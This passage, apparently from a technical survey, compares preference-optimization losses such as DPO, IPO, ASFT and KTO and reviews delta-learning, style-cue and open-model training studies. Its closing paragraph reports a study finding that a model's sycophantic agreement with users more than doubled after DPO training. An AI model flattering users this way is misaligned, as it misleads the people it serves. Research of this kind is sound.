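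Such distant targets also mean that the two squared terms push almost equally hard. The same is true of the other pointwise losses that use implicit rewards, because a small β keeps their sigmoids close to the middle of their range. Suppose that training lowers the preferred response by 100 nats and the dispreferred one by 300. With the best settings for Llama 8B, the incentives change as follows:

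| Loss | Best β | d_w, compared with the start | d_l, compared with the start | Incentive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.003 | 71% | 71% | 1 |
| IPO | 0.001 | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| APO-Zero | 0.003 | 98% | 82% | 1.19 |
| NCA | 0.0003 | 105% | 96% | 1.09 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.0003 | 106% | 82% | 1.29 |

Even after such a large change, the ratios of the pointwise losses stay near 1, so the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues does not test the strong separation that Bounded-DPO or a dual-clip loss with close thresholds would produce. It does offer indirect evidence against strong separation, because the larger values of β in its grids, at which these losses separate the responses sooner, scored lower.

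In the same calculation, DPO and IPO push 30% to 40% less on a pair once it is well separated, which leaves more of each update for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. The pointwise losses keep pushing at nearly full strength. This difference could account for part of the gap, since dropping well-separated pairs also gave better results in the hinge experiments in *RePO*.

### Biases particular to a prompt

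Gorbatovski and colleagues offer a related explanation. They define a prompt's bias as the average score of the responses to it. A pairwise loss does not directly train the model to change this average, because the average cancels in the margin, whereas a pointwise loss usually does. For ASFT, the effect of shifting both scores together vanishes only when the scaled scores are equal and opposite, so training pulls each prompt's average towards zero even if the model already ranks the pair correctly.

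They argue that this correction uses up some of the model's capacity. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity for both the correction and the ranking, so the two types of loss perform equally well. On a very hard task, it has too little capacity even to correct the bias, and the two losses again perform alike. On tasks of intermediate difficulty, correcting the bias takes capacity that the model could have used to rank difficult pairs.

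To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data. Each prompt was a random number between 0 and 1 and had two responses with random quality scores, centred so that they summed to zero. In the biased version of the data, both scores were 0.9 higher whenever the prompt was below 0.5. For example, scores of 0.2 and −0.2 would become 1.1 and 0.7, and the first response would still be preferred. The network received the prompt and one response's score and produced its own score. They varied the size of its hidden layer from one to eight units and averaged the results over 1,000 random seeds.

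All losses ranked equally well without the bias. When the bias was present, pointwise losses removed more of it from the network's scores than pairwise losses did. The accuracy of the two types overlapped in networks with one hidden unit, pairwise losses were clearly more accurate with three, and the difference disappeared with more than four.

This experiment shows that the mechanism can operate, but its design favours pairwise losses. A network can rank every pair correctly by copying the response's score, but under a pointwise loss it must also learn to subtract 0.9 for half of the prompts. In the real models, prompt bias was higher after pairwise training on Llama 8B, as the explanation predicts, but the results on Llama 3B were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues also had no independent measure of difficulty. They classed the 3B chat task as hard and the summarisation task as easy based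 on the results, which makes the explanation difficult to refute. They leave open whether removing the bias is ever useful.

### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* how much a model can learn from the difference between two responses when neither is good. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They then trained two Llama models either to imitate the remaining preferred responses or, with DPO, to prefer them to the dispreferred ones. In another experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers paired with those of the weaker 3B model. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

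| Model and pairs | Before training | SFT on preferred responses | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Imitation lowered the score each time, and DPO raised it slightly. Swapping the preference labels in the last experiment lowered the score to 63.2, so the gain depended on which response was labeled as preferred.

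The effect is larger in an artificial task. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the preferred answer and two in the dispreferred answer raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The model learned from the pairs that more headings are better, but not how many are enough. A decoupled loss that kept raising the probability of the three-heading answers would have pulled the model back towards three.

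At a larger scale, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Training it with DPO to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over answers from the 1.5B version raised the average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0. Training it to prefer the 1.5B model's answers over those of a 0.5B model raised the average to 59.3, even though the 1.5B model averages 45.8. About a third of the largest gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, but the other ten benchmarks also rose by an average of 4.4 points. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that pairs from weaker models also improve reasoning models.

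To explain the effect, Geng and colleagues analysed a simple classifier, the student, that learns from two imperfect teachers. On average, training moves the student's parameters towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Mistakes that the teachers share cancel, so training can improve the student even if both teachers are worse than it is. For an 80%-accurate student and teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once the problem has more than 2,000 dimensions.

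The loss in this analysis is −(z_w − z_l), the plain difference of the log-probabilities. It is also a sum of one term for each response, so it counts as both coupled and decoupled. The result therefore doesn't depend on DPO's shared weight, but it does depend on equal incentives, as one can see by rewriting the general training step:

d_w s_w − d_l s_l = d_l (s_w − s_l) + (d_w − d_l) s_w

The first part is a step in DPO's direction. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, with weight d_w − d_l. Any method that raises the incentive ratio above 1 adds this fine-tuning. In the running example, with a ratio of 1.5, it accounts for all of the preferred response's improvement over DPO. The experiments above suggest that it would do harm when the preferred response is worse than the model's own responses. Geng and colleagues obtained their gains with DPO and SimPO, so whether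 a decoupled loss would lose those gains remains untested.

### Style cues in pairs from two models

A model can also learn the wrong thing from relative labels. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) replaced the responses in the preference data for OLMo2-1B, a small open model, with responses from a single pair of models, and always marked the larger model's response as preferred. Training on the original data, which had responses from many models and used a language model as judge, raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

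They trace the failure to habits of the two generators. Suppose that the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. If the answers are independent, the presence of bullet points predicts the label with an accuracy of

½ + ½ × |0.9 − 0.3| = 80%

Such a cue does not average out as the dataset grows. The preferred answer was longer in 82% of the pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 55% in the original data. For one pair of generators, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the preferred and dispreferred answers to GSM8K problems using only their formatting. During training, the models ranked far more of the single-source pairs correctly than of the original pairs, but their benchmark scores hardly improved.

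Mixing nine generators without a judge helped three of the four models that Curci and colleagues tested, but the gains were still well below those from judged data. On Gemma2-2B, for example, mixing raised the average gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points. Curci and colleagues did not alter the style cues directly, so these results support their explanation only indirectly.

By contrast, Geng and colleagues raised OLMo-2-7B's average from 50.0 to 55.0 with a single pair of generators. The difference is hard to explain because the studies used different model sizes, generators and benchmarks. In any case, the problem is in the labels, so a decoupled loss would also reward a formatting habit that appears mostly in preferred answers.

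### Which data could favour decoupled losses?

The clearest case is feedback without pairs, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels on single answers. To use DPO, a developer could pair a liked answer to one prompt with a disliked answer to another, but then the normalising constants would no longer cancel. KTO, which Chen, Wu and colleagues describe as a method for unpaired data, avoids this pairing. The comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues has little bearing on this case because all its data came in pairs.

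The evidence for decoupling is less clear in mathematics. Linear Preference Optimization raised a model's GSM8K score where DPO lowered it. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, however, tuned DPO raised Qwen 14B's GSM8K score from 71.6% to 87.3%, and Cal-DPO reached 87.6%. So decoupling isn't always necessary, even when the model has good solutions to imitate. It may matter more when the model hasn't yet learned to imitate those solutions or when DPO is poorly tuned.

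The evidence is mixed when a stronger model writes the preferred answers, as in distillation. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets using seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the one being trained. But DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model improved the trained model more than SFT on answers from the 72B model did, so contrasting preferred and dispreferred answers was more useful than imitation alone.

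Training on two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. Both paired preferred answers from the 72B model with dispreferred answers from the 32B or 14B model. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both responses, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it taught the model to avoid good behaviour. SFT on the preferred answers should help here and the quality gap is small, so these are the pairs where a higher incentive ratio is most likely to help, though Geng and colleagues did not try one.

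Ratings might help identify such pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) proposes losses that also use the difference between the two responses' ratings. That difference shows when the preferred response is only slightly better than the other. To decide whether both responses should become more likely, we would also need their absolute ratings.

With safety data, the dispreferred answer is often one that the model should never give. DPO usually lowers that answer's probability further than many decoupled methods, such as the dual-clip loss and Bounded-DPO, which eventually weaken the downward push to protect the preferred answer. But DPO can move probability to other unsafe answers, as it did in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues. In that experiment, choosing pairs whose two answers differed clearly worked better than adding a fine-tuning term. For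 safety data, then, the choice of pairs has better support than the choice of loss.

### Tuning and the starting model

Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from unequal tuning. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added β to ASFT and ORPO and tuned it, win rates on TL;DR rose by 43.4 points for ASFT and 7.0 for ORPO. Without this change, ASFT would have looked like a failed method on a task where the tuned losses barely differ. The best β for DPO also varied, from 0.05 on TL;DR to 0.003 for Llama 8B on chat data. The usual default of 0.1 is more than thirty times the chat value, so a new loss may beat DPO at the default β only because DPO was poorly tuned.

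The comparison also depends on how much supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model has had. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 8B on UltraFeedback without a separate SFT stage, ORPO and ASFT were nearly tied on AlpacaEval 2, at 14.8% and 14.5%. With a separate stage, they reached 24.1% and 16.4%, but keeping the fine-tuning term in the loss after that stage lowered the scores to 13.4% and 11.4%. The model had already been fine-tuned on the same preferred responses, so it had little left to learn from imitating them. In another test, ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO when SFT used only 3% of the UltraChat data. The advantage of pairwise losses appeared more generally once SFT used over 5% of the data.

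### What developers of open models use

*Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the Allen Institute for AI chose DPO for this family of models because further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made its model worse. The institute instead paired such traces with much weaker ones, following the delta learning approach, and then used reinforcement learning. The table shows the reasoning models' scores after each stage.

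| Benchmark | 32B: SFT → DPO → reinforcement learning | 7B: SFT → DPO → reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 |
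| Safety | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 |

DPO produced most of the total gain in mathematics and programming, and reinforcement learning worked better after DPO than directly after SFT. Instruction following got worse under DPO at both sizes, which fits Curci and colleagues' finding that adding more generators helped most on IFEval. Safety improved only a little. The stated reasons for using DPO concern the data and the limits of imitation, so the choice is not evidence that DPO would beat a decoupled loss on the same pairs.

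*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on the same kind of data. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and extra training mechanisms spread the work evenly. A first DPO run left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The same recipe caused no such problem in an ordinary dense model, which suggests that the loss alone was not the cause. When the developers switched off the balancing mechanisms during DPO, the model became more helpful without losing its reasoning ability.

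The choice of pairs can also have side effects that benchmarks miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. DPO only on pairs chosen by a GPT judge led to less of this behaviour than DPO only on delta learning pairs.
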